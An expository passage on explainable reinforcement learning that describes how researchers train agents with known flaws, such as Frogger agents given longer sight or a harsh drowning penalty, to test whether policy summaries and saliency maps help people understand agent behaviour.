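# Reinforcement-learning agents built with known limitations to test explanations

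## Why explanation research needs agents whose flaws are known

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers call the program the agent, and they call everything it acts on the environment. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the positions of all the cars on a video game screen. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number that may be negative. A reward function written by the designer produces these numbers. Over many games the agent learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. A good policy collects a lot of reward over the whole game, even if that means giving some up on the next move.

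A policy can play well and still be hard to understand. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to describe policies to people, such as developers looking for a fault or users deciding how far to trust an agent. Its methods produce pictures, video clips and sentences, and researchers need to check whether this output describes the agent accurately. One way is to train agents with flaws that the researchers introduce deliberately.

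### What an agent learns

Many agents choose by comparing Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_b Q^*(s',b)$$

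Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$, and the last term is the value of the best action $b$ in $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

At the start the agent knows neither the chances nor the rewards. Q-learning, the best-known algorithm for this situation, gets round the problem by playing. Every move yields a sample (state, action, reward, next state), and the algorithm shifts its estimate towards what the sample suggests:

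$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves each time.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor whose four squares are, from left to right, a pit, A, B and a charger. Reaching the charger gives a reward of 10 and falling into the pit gives −20; both end the run. Any other move gives −1. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, the learning rate $\alpha$ is 1, and every estimate starts at 0. On its first run, the robot goes right from A, and the estimate for that move becomes −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1. It then goes right from B and reaches the charger, so the estimate for that move becomes 10. If it takes the same route again, the estimate for going right from A becomes −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, because it now includes the discounted value of reaching the charger from B. Once the robot has also tried going left from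 both squares, the estimate for that move is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 from B and −20 from A.

The robot loses a point when it moves from A to B, yet that move has a Q-value of 8. Sequeira and Gervasio count this kind of delay among the reasons agents are hard to explain, since an important action may earn nothing at the time. A trained agent takes the action with the highest value, and its table doesn't record how that value was reached. A video game has too many possible screens to list in a table, so a neural network estimates the values or picks the actions directly from the pixels, an approach called deep reinforcement learning. Nobody can read the reasons for an action from the network's weights.

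Four kinds of explanation come up again and again in this field:

- A policy summary is a short set of clips or images chosen to show how an agent behaves in general. People cannot review what an agent would do in every state, as *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out, so something has to do the choosing.
- A saliency map marks the parts of the input that most affect the agent's choice. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make one by blurring a small patch of the screen, measuring how much the network's output changes, and repeating this across the image.
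- A counterfactual state is a slightly changed version of a situation in which the agent would act differently. In an example from Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, one enemy vanishes from a frame of the arcade game Space Invaders, and the agent moves right where it had moved left and fired.
- Reward decomposition splits a Q-value into the share expected from each kind of reward. The robot's 8 at square A would split into 9 from the charger and −1 from the cost of moving.

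### The missing answer key

Someone explaining an image classifier has labelled photographs to work with, but reinforcement learning has no such list of correct answers, as Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. No record states what a game-playing agent was trying to do in a given frame, so even when an explanation sounds right, there is usually nothing to check it against.

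*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) shows how often researchers stop at a plausible story. Its review of 90 papers connected with saliency maps found 46 claims about agents, in 11 papers, that rested on such maps. Forty of the claims went beyond where the agent's attention lay and proposed what it had learned. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested. One was that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would show that it had not.

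Atrey and colleagues then tested a few explanations of this type themselves. In Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, strong agents are known for digging a tunnel through the bricks. The saliency map for their agent highlighted the tunnel, but the highlight did not follow when the experimenters moved the tunnel sideways or mirrored the whole scene, as it should have if the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. In Amidar, a maze game, the map highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent was using the score as a guide. When the experimenters froze the score, randomised it, reset it or ran it backwards, the agent's points total fell by different amounts, but the saliency on the score hardly changed. An enemy's distance from the player was also barely related to its saliency, contrary to the impression that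 nearby enemies are highlighted more than distant ones.

These tests are persuasive evidence against those particular explanations, but they don't show what the Breakout agent had learned, because it was an ordinary agent and even its makers didn't know. Such experiments can rule out wrong explanations one at a time without ever establishing which one is right.

The most common alternative is to ask people whether an explanation helped them. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) criticize the assumption behind such ratings, which they summarize as "If enough people feel that they understand, then they do." Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that ratings measure only opinions, and later evidence that confident users are often wrong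 supports this objection. Asking people to predict the agent's next action is better, because researchers can check the answer. But agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, and someone who predicts one of them may not know what the goal is.

### Putting the flaw in on purpose

Designing an agent with a known limitation avoids this problem. The researcher makes a specific change to an agent's inputs or rewards, trains it, and checks how its play differs from that of an agent without the change. The researcher then shows people an explanation of the agent and asks them a question whose answer is known from the change, such as what the agent cannot see. If they do no better than people who saw no explanation, the explanation has failed at that task, however convincing they found it.

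Rachum and colleagues proposed the newest version of the idea, a benchmark, in August 2026. They plan to break agents in known ways, then give each agent and one explanation method to a language model that writes code and must repair the agent. One of the faults is a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, in a small grid with treasures worth 10 points and 1 point. With a discount factor of 0.99, a large treasure five moves away is worth 10 × 0.99⁴, or about 9.6, now. With 0.3 it is worth about 0.08, so the agent prefers a small treasure on the next square, which is worth 1. An observer sees the agent collecting small treasures, and a good explanation should help locate the cause.

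The benchmark's score is the share of lost performance that the repair wins back:

$$\text{repair score} = \frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

The main score is the share of the performance gap between the broken agent and one that never had the fault that the repair closes, limited to the range 0 to 1. If the broken agent earns 40, the sound one 100 and the repaired one 85, the score is 0.75. The baseline is the score for the same repair task done without an explanation. This design has no results yet. It also has an acknowledged weakness that affects the whole approach. Faults from a hand-made catalogue differ from those that arise in real systems, such as errors in a data pipeline, so success on catalogued faults is not direct evidence that a method works on real ones.

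### Three kinds of ground truth

In this literature, ground truth means whatever researchers know about an agent independently of the explanation. It can refer to the setting the designer changed, the behaviour the agent shows after training, or the information the agent actually uses. These three usually agree, but they can differ.

The setting is the most certain of these answer keys, because it is written in the code. Towers and colleagues rely on it when they ask people to pick the reward function an agent was trained on. But an agent can learn a different goal from the one its reward function sets. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game of running and jumping in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When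 the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. If an explanation had led people to say that this agent "wants to get to the right", they would have been marked wrong against the reward function, even though their answer described the agent better. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, so the setting is a safer answer key when training has forced the agent to distinguish the intended goal from others that often coincide with it.

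Researchers can guard against that mistake by letting the trained agent play many more games and counting what happens. Sequeira and Gervasio did this with their Frogger agents, which differed in sight and penalties, and compared viewers' answers with where each agent spent its time and lost its lives. Such counts show when a setting had no effect or an unexpected one, but not why an agent acts as it does. Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents on screens where a few extra pixels indicated the right move, and they could not distinguish these from normal agents by watching them play.

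The information the agent uses is the hardest of the three to establish. Deleting something from the screen controls what the agent sees at a given moment, but the agent may be able to do without it. When Olson and colleagues deleted the barriers that shelter the player's ship in Space Invaders, the agent still played as though it knew where they were, because it had learned their positions during training. A surer test is to alter the input after training and see whether the agent's action changes.

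Which of these truths matters depends on what the explanation is supposed to convey. A saliency map is meant to show what information an agent uses, so the agent's average score can't be used to judge whether the map is right. Clips of an agent's play mainly show its behaviour, so viewers who can't name a hidden cause after watching them may still have noticed everything the clips showed.

### Agents that differ only in training time

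There is an earlier and simpler way to obtain agents with a known difference, which is to stop their training at different points. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used it to test the policy summary method of that name. HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips by a measure of how much is at stake in each state:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

A state's importance here is its largest Q-value minus its smallest. In the robot's corridor, square A scores 8 − (−20) = 28 and square B scores 10 − 6.2 = 3.8, so a summary with room for one clip would show the robot at square A, beside the pit. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the idea of state importance to work by Clouse in 1996.

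In the experiments, the algorithm processed 50 simulated games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept the five most important moments, replacing the least important whenever it found a more important one. Each clip ran for 40 states, ten of them after the key moment, and the algorithm skipped at least 50 states before considering another. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, so that near-copies of the same scene don't fill it. *From Actions to Words* (2025) still uses the method as the baseline for a new kind of summary.

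Amir and Amir trained three agents, for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, and this ranking was the ground truth. Participants watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf, earning ten cents for each correct choice. The first experiment had 40 participants and compared HIGHLIGHTS summaries with clips from the start of play and random clips. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and about 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was statistically clear only for the pair trained for 400 and 2,000 games. Opening clips misled people about the easiest pair, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on.

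A second experiment, with 48 people, confirmed the advantage over random clips, this time without the restriction to one pair. On the hardest comparison, 200 games against 400, the odds of a correct choice were about four times as high with the diverse variant as with plain HIGHLIGHTS.

In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, also from 2018, Huang and colleagues similarly contrasted two agents that played Pong, a simple table-tennis game. One had trained for much longer than the other. People saw critical states, where one action is worth far more than the rest, and then said whether they would take over control in various situations. According to Sequeira and Gervasio, seeing the critical states led to an appropriate level of trust. In another part of the study, Huang and colleagues composed the sets of critical states by hand, with at most one error in each, to see how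 people react to different errors. They therefore knew each flaw exactly, but the flaws did not come from a trained agent.

Varying training time is an easy way to create agents that differ in skill, and the scores confirm that it worked. But it limits the questions researchers can ask, because they know which agent is better but not what is wrong with a given agent. The 200-game agent surely had particular weaknesses, but Amir and Amir had no independent record of them. Their participants could choose correctly based on any sign of general competence, and some did, remarking that one player had cleared more of the board. A correct choice made that way is little evidence that the person could foresee where the agent would fail.

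Looking more closely at a half-trained agent does not solve this problem. Greydanus and colleagues made saliency maps of agents at several stages of training and concluded that their half-trained Space Invaders agents were spraying bullets upward without aiming. That may well be right, but the evidence came from the maps, so the conclusion can't be used to test them.

Amir and Amir acknowledge a further difficulty with the importance score, which is that it uses the agent's own Q-values. A poor agent's Q-values may not reflect that a state is dangerous. If the robot had never fallen into the pit, its estimate for that move would still be 0, and square A would score 8 instead of 28. A weak agent can therefore produce a weak summary, and it is hard to separate the two problems in a study that varies only training time. Summaries can also hide a difference in skill. Amitai and Amir observe in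 *I Don't Think So* (2021) that two agents may agree in the states both rate as important, and so produce similar clips, even though their overall ability differs greatly.

Equally skilled agents can have different limitations. An agent that cannot judge distances may get the same score as one that overrates a certain danger, but they need different repairs. More training is the obvious remedy for an agent that has had too little, but it may not help one with a badly set sensor or a badly chosen penalty. To find out whether people can tell such cases apart, researchers have to build agents that are weak in different ways and know in advance which weakness each one has.

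## How three Frogger agents were given different sight and penalties

Sequeira and Gervasio built three agents for the arcade game Frogger and showed viewers videos of them. One agent has a badly set sensor, another has a badly chosen penalty, and the third plays well and serves as the comparison. Each has only four inputs and a table of Q-values instead of a neural network, so one can work out in some detail how a setting led to the agent's behaviour.

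### The game

The player moves frogs, one at a time, from a strip of grass at the bottom of the screen to the lilypads at the top. Each frog has to cross a road full of cars, a second strip of grass, and a river, where it must jump from log to log. The four actions are up, down, left and right, and each moves the frog 40 pixels. There is no action for staying still. When a frog reaches a lilypad, a new frog appears at the bottom. A level is complete when two frogs have reached lilypads. The lilypads then empty, and the cars and logs speed up.

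The player has three lives and loses one when a car hits the frog, when the frog lands in the water or rides a log off the screen, or when the moves run out. Sequeira and Gervasio give the limit as 100 moves per level, but the game program's documentation, *Frogger* (Sequeira and Gubert, 2020), describes it as a limit for each frog. The program randomises the intervals at which cars and logs appear, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one sequence of moves.

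### What the agents see

Each agent's state consists of four features, one for each direction, rather than the picture on the screen. Each feature has one of six values: empty, water, car, log, lilypad or bounds (the edge of the playing area), so there are at most 6⁴ = 1,296 states.

This description uses "empty" for both road and grass, so a frog with nothing near it cannot tell which it is on. It does not distinguish between types of car or include the number of moves left, and it indicates the frog's position only near an edge. The agents also have no memory of earlier states. The log feature provides more information, because it estimates where the neighbouring logs are about to be. But the estimate does not use their true speeds, and a frog that jumps towards a "log" can still land in the water.

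Two vision ranges determine when a feature takes the value "car". The horizontal range applies to cars to the left and right in the frog's own lane, and the vertical range applies to cars above and below. A car does not have to be exactly in line with the frog to count. In the example Sequeira and Gervasio illustrate, the downward feature is "car" although the car is off to one side.

The three agents had these settings:

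| Agent | Horizontal vision range | Vertical vision range | Reward for a death in the river | Starting Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 60 pixels (1.5 moves) | 40 pixels (1 move) | −200 | 5,000 |
| High-vision | 140 pixels (3.5 moves) | 120 pixels (3 moves) | −200 | 5,000 |
| Fear-water | 60 pixels (1.5 moves) | 40 pixels (1 move) | −10,000 | 0 |

Sequeira and Gervasio tuned the optimized agent by experiment until it played very well. The high-vision agent represents a system whose sensors are poorly suited to the task, and it differs from the optimized agent only in its two vision ranges. The fear-water agent represents a system whose designer chose the wrong rewards. It has the same vision ranges as the optimized agent but a different penalty and different starting Q-values.

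### Rewards and training

Every agent received 5,000 points when a frog reached a lilypad, −200 for a death, −300 for losing all its lives and −1 for each step. The only exception was that the fear-water agent received −10,000 for dying in the river.

Each agent trained by Q-learning for 2,000 games. A game ended when the agent had lost its three lives or made 300 moves. During training the agent chose its moves by a softmax rule, which favours actions with high Q-values but leaves the others some chance. In its standard form, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$. The number $\beta$, called the temperature, controls how much chance the other actions get, and in game number $e$ it was

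$$\beta = 0.05 + 20 \times 0.995^{e}$$

so it fell from about 20 to about 0.05. The agents then played another 2,000 games as a test, at the lowest temperature, where they almost always took the action with the highest Q-value.

A temperature of 20 is low for a game with rewards in the thousands. If the standard rule applies to the raw Q-values, an action valued 100 points below another is about 150 times less likely to be chosen, even at the start of training. Most exploration therefore has to come from the starting Q-values rather than from random moves.

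*On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) defines starting values as optimistic if they are at least as high as the true values under the best policy. An agent that starts with 5,000 in every cell of its table finds that most moves are worth less. It lowers its estimate for each move it tries, which makes less familiar moves look better, so it keeps trying new ones until one earns a high reward. Learning curves averaged over 100 training runs fit this account. The optimized agent learned to reach the lilypads around game 1,250, about five-eighths of the way through training. The temperature was below 0.1 by then, so lucky random moves are an unlikely explanation.

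### What happened in the test games

| Agent | Mean level | River deaths | Car deaths | Lives lost to the move limit | Total lives lost | Mean steps per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 | 3,460 | 288 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 | 4,326 | 291 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 | 6,000 | 222 |

The optimized agent crossed the river far more often than the others and usually survived, though it lost more than twice as many lives there as on the road. Its mean level of 4.6 implies 3.6 completed levels, and therefore at least 7.2 frogs on lilypads per game, against about 1.2 river deaths. Roughly 86% of the frogs that either crossed the river or died in it therefore got across. The imperfect log feature accounts for some of the river deaths, and the logs get faster as the agent advances.

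The high-vision agent had few river deaths because few of its frogs reached the river. Running out of moves accounted for 70% of the lives it lost. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute this to caution on the road, where the agent spent more of its time, and add that cars hit it significantly less often than they hit the others. That is true of the totals, but the high-vision agent delivered only two or three frogs per game, while the optimized agent delivered seven or eight. For each frog delivered, the high-vision agent had at least twice as many car deaths, even though the optimized agent faced faster traffic at the higher levels. Its caution made each moment on the road safer, but it spent so much longer there that the whole trip was more dangerous.

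The fear-water agent never died in the river and never completed a level. It lost all three lives in each of its 2,000 games, 60% of them to cars and the rest to the move limit.

### Why longer sight made the agent worse

The state records that a car is visible but not how far away it is. This is a problem for the high-vision agent, even though registering cars sooner ought to give it more time to avoid them. For the optimized agent, "car" on the left means that a car is within one and a half moves, which is usually a good reason to react. For the high-vision agent, the same value covers both a car that is about to hit the frog and one that is three and a half moves away. The right action may differ, but the agent has only one set of Q-values for both cases.

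*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls this kind of confusion state aliasing, and points out that an observation can be accurate without identifying the situation. The high-vision agent's sensor is accurate, since there really is a car. Better training would not remove the difficulty. As *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) explains, even perfect knowledge of the optimal policy does not help an agent that cannot tell which state it is in.

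As an invented example, suppose stepping forward is worth 1,000 points if the nearest car is far away and −200 if it is close, and waiting is worth 900. An agent that can tell the cases apart steps forward when the car is far away and waits when it is close. If the agent can't tell them apart and a quarter of the cars it registers are close, stepping forward is worth 0.75 × 1,000 − 0.25 × 200 = 700, so it always waits, although it should go three times out of four. If only one car in twenty is close, stepping forward is worth 940, so the agent always goes and dies one time in twenty. An agent that can't tell close cars from distant ones can therefore be too slow in some states and too bold in others, which would explain how the high-vision agent could run out of moves so often and still have so many car deaths per frog.

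With the wider range, the frog also has to wait longer for a clear reading, because its own lane must be free of cars for 140 pixels on either side before both features stop showing a car, compared with 60 for the optimized agent. The frog cannot stay still, so it waits by stepping sideways or backwards, and these steps count towards the limit.

The agents' records support this explanation. For the high-vision agent, Sequeira and Gervasio found 20 state-action pairs after which the next state was hard to predict, compared with 9 for the optimized agent. They also found 10 states in which the high-vision agent nearly always chose the same action, compared with 33 for the optimized agent. The numbers depend on where they set the thresholds, but both differences are in the direction that aliasing would produce.

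The agents may have lost some lives to the move limit because they were moving in loops. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a corridor of four cells in which an agent registers only whether there is a wall directly to its left or right, so the two middle cells look identical to it. An agent without memory can get trapped whether it always goes right or always goes left in those cells, so its best option may be to choose at random. The Frogger agents had no memory and almost no randomness in the test games, so similar traps were possible, though the death counts don't measure how common they were.

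Seeing farther can help an agent. A thesis by Janssens describes earlier experiments with the game Tron in which agents received a grid of the cells around them. Agents did better with a larger grid than with a smaller one, but seeing the full board rarely improved results further. A grid shows the position of everything in it, so enlarging it adds information. But a sensor that only reports "car" doesn't distinguish near cars from distant ones, so extending its range makes its reading less informative about danger.

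The high-vision agent also learned to avoid the left side of the road and cross on the right, which its settings do not obviously imply. Most lanes run from left to right, so cars enter at the left edge, where the agent has no warning of a car about to enter the lane above. Because it crossed the road on the right, it mostly used the right side of the river too. Someone watching might reasonably describe the agent as preferring the right without suspecting that it sees farther than the others.

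The comparison between these two agents is a fair test of the effect of sight because their rewards, starting values and training were the same. It cannot separate the effects of horizontal and vertical range, since both changed together. It also provides little evidence about agents that cannot see far enough, a limitation that later researchers gave to their own Frogger agents.

### What the river penalty does

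A larger penalty for failure raises the chance of success that an agent needs before a risk is worth taking. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives a way to calculate the break-even point for any reward function. Let $A$ be a failed attempt, $B$ the safe alternative and $C$ a success, and let $G$ be the total reward in each case. The agent should be indifferent between trying and not trying when the chance of success $p$ satisfies

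$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

Treat the river as a single all-or-nothing jump that is worth 5,000 points if it succeeds, and let not jumping be worth 0. If failure costs $c$ points, the break-even chance is

$$p = \frac{c}{5{,}000 + c}$$

The break-even chance of success is 200/5,200, or about 4%, with the ordinary penalty of 200, and 10,000/15,000, or about 67%, with the penalty of 10,000. The ordinary agent should therefore take almost any jump, while the fear-water agent should jump only if it expects to succeed at least two times out of three. A real crossing takes several jumps, so each one must be more likely to succeed. With three equally risky jumps, each would need a success rate of about 34% under the ordinary penalty and 87% under the larger one.

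The larger penalty does not fully explain the fear-water agent's behavior. Sequeira and Gervasio say that the penalty, which is twice the lilypad reward, prevents the agent from reaching any lilypad. But even with that penalty, attempting a whole crossing is worthwhile if more than about 67% of attempts succeed, and the optimized agent got about 86% of its frogs across the river. At that rate, an attempt is worth about 0.86 × 5,000 − 0.14 × 10,000 = 2,900 points. The fear-water agent has the same inputs and actions as the optimized agent, so it could have followed the same policy.

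Under the fear-water agent's reward function, the optimized agent's play over a whole game would earn roughly 36,000 points for lilypads and lose about 12,000 for river deaths, plus a few hundred for everything else. The fear-water agent's own play earns about −1,100. (Both figures leave out the discount factor.) So the fear-water agent plays badly by its own reward function. Because of the penalty, a beginner who usually falls in can expect to lose points by trying to cross the river, and an agent that gives up at that stage never learns that a skilled player would gain points by crossing.

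*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* describes the same danger in driving. If the penalty for collisions is too high, a learning algorithm may get stuck in a policy of not moving because its current driving is too unsafe. The paper proposes starting with a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves, neither of which changes the final reward function. Something similar might work for the fear-water agent, so "the penalty is too high" may be an incomplete diagnosis, even though a designer added the penalty on purpose.

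The agent learned instead to cross the road on the right until it reaches the top lane, and then to avoid cars by going left. Its highest-valued state has water above, a car below, nothing to the right and the edge of the screen to the left. In the optimized agent's highest-valued states, the frog sits on a log facing a lilypad.

Most of the fear-water agent's 3,604 car deaths probably happened because it has no action for staying still. A frog on the middle strip of grass has to move at every step, and if it will not go up into the river, it can only go sideways or back down to the road. Sequeira and Gervasio report that cars usually hit this agent when it moves down from the middle strip, and that it can still cross the road and avoid cars. Its trouble with cars is mostly a consequence of avoiding the river, but someone looking only at a count of deaths by cause would think it needs help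 with traffic.

### The second change to the fear-water agent

The other possible reason for the agent's behaviour is its starting Q-values. Sequeira and Gervasio lowered them from 5,000 to 0 to make the agent less likely to reach a lilypad through exploration alone, and they list this among the causes of its poor play. The change was reasonable if they wanted an agent that would reliably fail, but it means the behaviour cannot be attributed to the penalty alone.

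In a simplified version of the game, a death ends the run, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. One failed jump moves the agent's estimate for jumping halfway from its starting value to the penalty. While the agent wanders on the grass, it loses 1 point per move. Wandering forever is worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, so the estimates for the harmless moves gradually fall from their starting value towards −10. The agent tries the jump again only if those estimates fall below the estimate for jumping.

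| Starting Q-value | River penalty | Estimate after one failed jump | Does the agent try again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −200 | 2,400 | Yes |
| 5,000 | −10,000 | −2,500 | No |
| 0 | −200 | −100 | No |
| 0 | −10,000 | −5,000 | No |

In this example, either change is enough to keep the agent out of the river, but the relative effect of the two changes depends on the learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, the agent that starts at 5,000 gives up only after four failures in a row under the larger penalty, while the agent that starts at 0 still gives up after a single failure under the ordinary one. Random moves would give all of these agents some further chances, especially early in training. The example therefore does not establish what happened in Frogger, but it shows that a low starting value could produce an apparent fear of water without an unusual penalty.

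There is also a mathematical reason to regard the starting values as more than a technical detail. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that raising an agent's starting Q-values has the same effect on learning as paying it a certain extra reward. If the starting values go up by an amount $\Phi(s)$ in each state, the equivalent extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

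$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For the optimized agent, $\Phi$ is 5,000 everywhere. With a discount factor of 0.9, $F$ is then 0.9 × 5,000 − 5,000 = −500. Starting at 5,000 is thus equivalent to starting at 0 and losing an additional 500 points for every move that does not end the game. This penalty gives the agent a strong incentive to find something better than wandering on the grass. The fear-water agent had no such incentive. In effect, the experimenters changed two of that agent's rewards during training, one for drowning and one for doing nothing useful.

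The proof compares two learners that go through the same sequence of experiences, a condition that *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) describes as unrealistically strict. Extra rewards of this form leave the optimal policy unchanged, so an agent that kept exploring for long enough would eventually overcome bad starting values, but two thousand games may not be enough. Wiewiora notes that when starting values are below the true ones, the time an agent needs to find a goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

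*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows how much learning can depend on an agent's initial Q-values. The agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid, with extra rewards that already indicated the best moves. When its Q-values started at 0, it quickly learned a good route, although its performance took longer to settle. When they started at 1 or −1, with the same task and rewards, it had not converged after 100,000 training steps.

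To separate the effects of the penalty and the low starting values in Frogger, the most useful control would be an agent with the −10,000 penalty and the usual starting values of 5,000. If it also stayed out of the river, the penalty would be sufficient by itself, but if it learned to cross, the original result must also have depended on the low starting values. A second control, with the ordinary −200 penalty and starting values of 0, would show whether the low starting values are sufficient without the larger penalty. Neither agent should take much computing to train. The study's public code, SRI International's *Interestingness XRL*, keeps the reward function and training settings in an editable file, and a single command trains an agent 100 times. Repeated runs would matter because one early success on the logs could be enough for a fear-water agent to learn to cross the river.

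## What viewers learned from videos of the Frogger agents

Sequeira and Gervasio trained the three agents to test a new way of choosing clips for a policy summary. HIGHLIGHTS picks only moments when a wrong action would most reduce the agent's expected reward. Their program selects several kinds of moment, which they call interestingness elements, so that viewers see weaknesses as well as strengths. These include situations that the agent rarely meets or in which it has no settled choice. Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio had proposed the scheme a year earlier in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection* (2019), and the Frogger study tested it on people.

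### Choosing the clips

While an agent plays, the program records how often the agent visits each state, which action it takes there and which state follows. It uses this record and the Q-values to pick out seven kinds of moment.

In Frogger, a state was frequent if the agent had visited it at least 15,000 times in its 4,000 training and test games, and rare if the agent had visited it 150 times or fewer. Frequent states show the agent's usual play. A rare state may be one the agent hardly explored, or one it learned to avoid after something bad happened there.

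For certain and uncertain choices, the program measures how evenly the agent spreads its actions in a state:

$$\xi(s) = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{a} p(a \mid s)\,\ln p(a \mid s)$$

Here $p(a \mid s)$ is the share of visits to state $s$ on which the agent took action $a$, and $N$ is the number of actions, which is four in Frogger. The sum is the entropy, and dividing by $\ln N$ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that goes up on 98% of its visits and left on the other 2% scores about 0.07. One that splits its moves 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% scores about 0.92. Sequeira and Gervasio counted a choice as certain at 0.1 or below and uncertain at 0.85 or above. Since the shares include training games, a state can count as uncertain because the agent took a long time to learn it, even if the agent now chooses consistently there.

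The value of a state is its largest Q-value. A state is a high point if no state the agent has reached from it in one step has a higher value, and a low point if none has a lower value. The optimized agent's low points included the bottom corners of the screen and the position where a new frog starts. The fear-water agent's lowest point was being surrounded by cars.

The last element is a sequence that leads from a low point to a high point. The program treats the states as places on a map and the agent's moves as roads between them, then uses a route-finding algorithm to find the most likely path to each high point. It multiplies each path's likelihood by the value of its high point and picks the path with the highest result. For example, it would choose a 60% likely path to a state worth 3,000 points (a product of 1,800) over a 30% likely path to a state worth 5,000 (a product of 1,500).

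An ordinary clip lasted 21 steps, or about five seconds, with the chosen moment in the middle. A sequence could last up to 80 steps. When there were more candidates than places, the program tended to choose moments with very different game scores, so that viewers saw both early and late play. It took all clips from the test games, although the counts also covered training. The videos hid the level, the score, the remaining lives and the remaining moves.

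### The viewers and their questions

Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each $7.50. The participants read the rules of Frogger and took a five-question quiz. The researchers excluded five people who either got two or fewer answers right or finished the whole survey in under six minutes, leaving 77.

There were eleven kinds of summary. Six contained four clips of a single type, such as four low points. Three had two clips of one type and two of its opposite. One had six clips, one of each type, and the last was a single sequence. Each person saw six kinds, chosen at random, and 36 to 50 people judged each kind. The three agents' videos appeared side by side in random order. Sequeira and Gervasio called the agents "players" in the instructions and told viewers that each set of videos showed new ones, so that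 viewers would think they were watching people and would judge every set afresh.

After each set, viewers answered four questions about each player, and the study paired each question with a measure from the 2,000 test games:

| Question | Form of answer | Measure it was paired with |
|---|---|---|
| Time: where does the player normally spend more time? | Any of four regions | Share of game time in each region |
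| Practice: where does the player need more practice? | Any of four regions | Deaths in each region, without lives lost to the move limit |
| Level: is the player "capable of reaching advanced levels"? | Agreement from 1 to 5 | Mean level reached |
| Help: does the player need help "to be better at the game"? | Agreement from 1 to 5 | Mean lives lost per game |

The four regions were the river, the middle strip of grass, the road and the bottom strip. The fifth question was about how confident the viewers were in their answers.

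None of these questions is about how far a player can see or what it is trying to avoid. A viewer could answer all four correctly without suspecting a badly set sensor or a huge penalty for drowning. The study tested whether people noticed the effects of each designed limitation, not whether they could identify the limitation. Sequeira and Gervasio believe that viewers can also learn from the clips what to adjust in an agent, but their questions did not test that.

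For the two questions about regions, they turned the viewers' answers into four shares that add up to 1, did the same with the performance measure, and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of shares:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\frac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M_i=\frac{P_i+Q_i}{2}$$

$P_i$ is region $i$'s share of the answers, and $Q_i$ is its share of the measure. The result is 0 if the shares match exactly and 1 if they do not overlap. For the level and help ratings, the researchers used the Hellinger distance, which is also 0 for an exact match and 1 for no overlap.

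### Which summaries worked

The choice of clips affected what viewers thought. For example, their answers about time on the road differed significantly between summaries for all three agents. The table shows the divergence between viewers' answers and the agents' records, so lower numbers mean more accurate answers.

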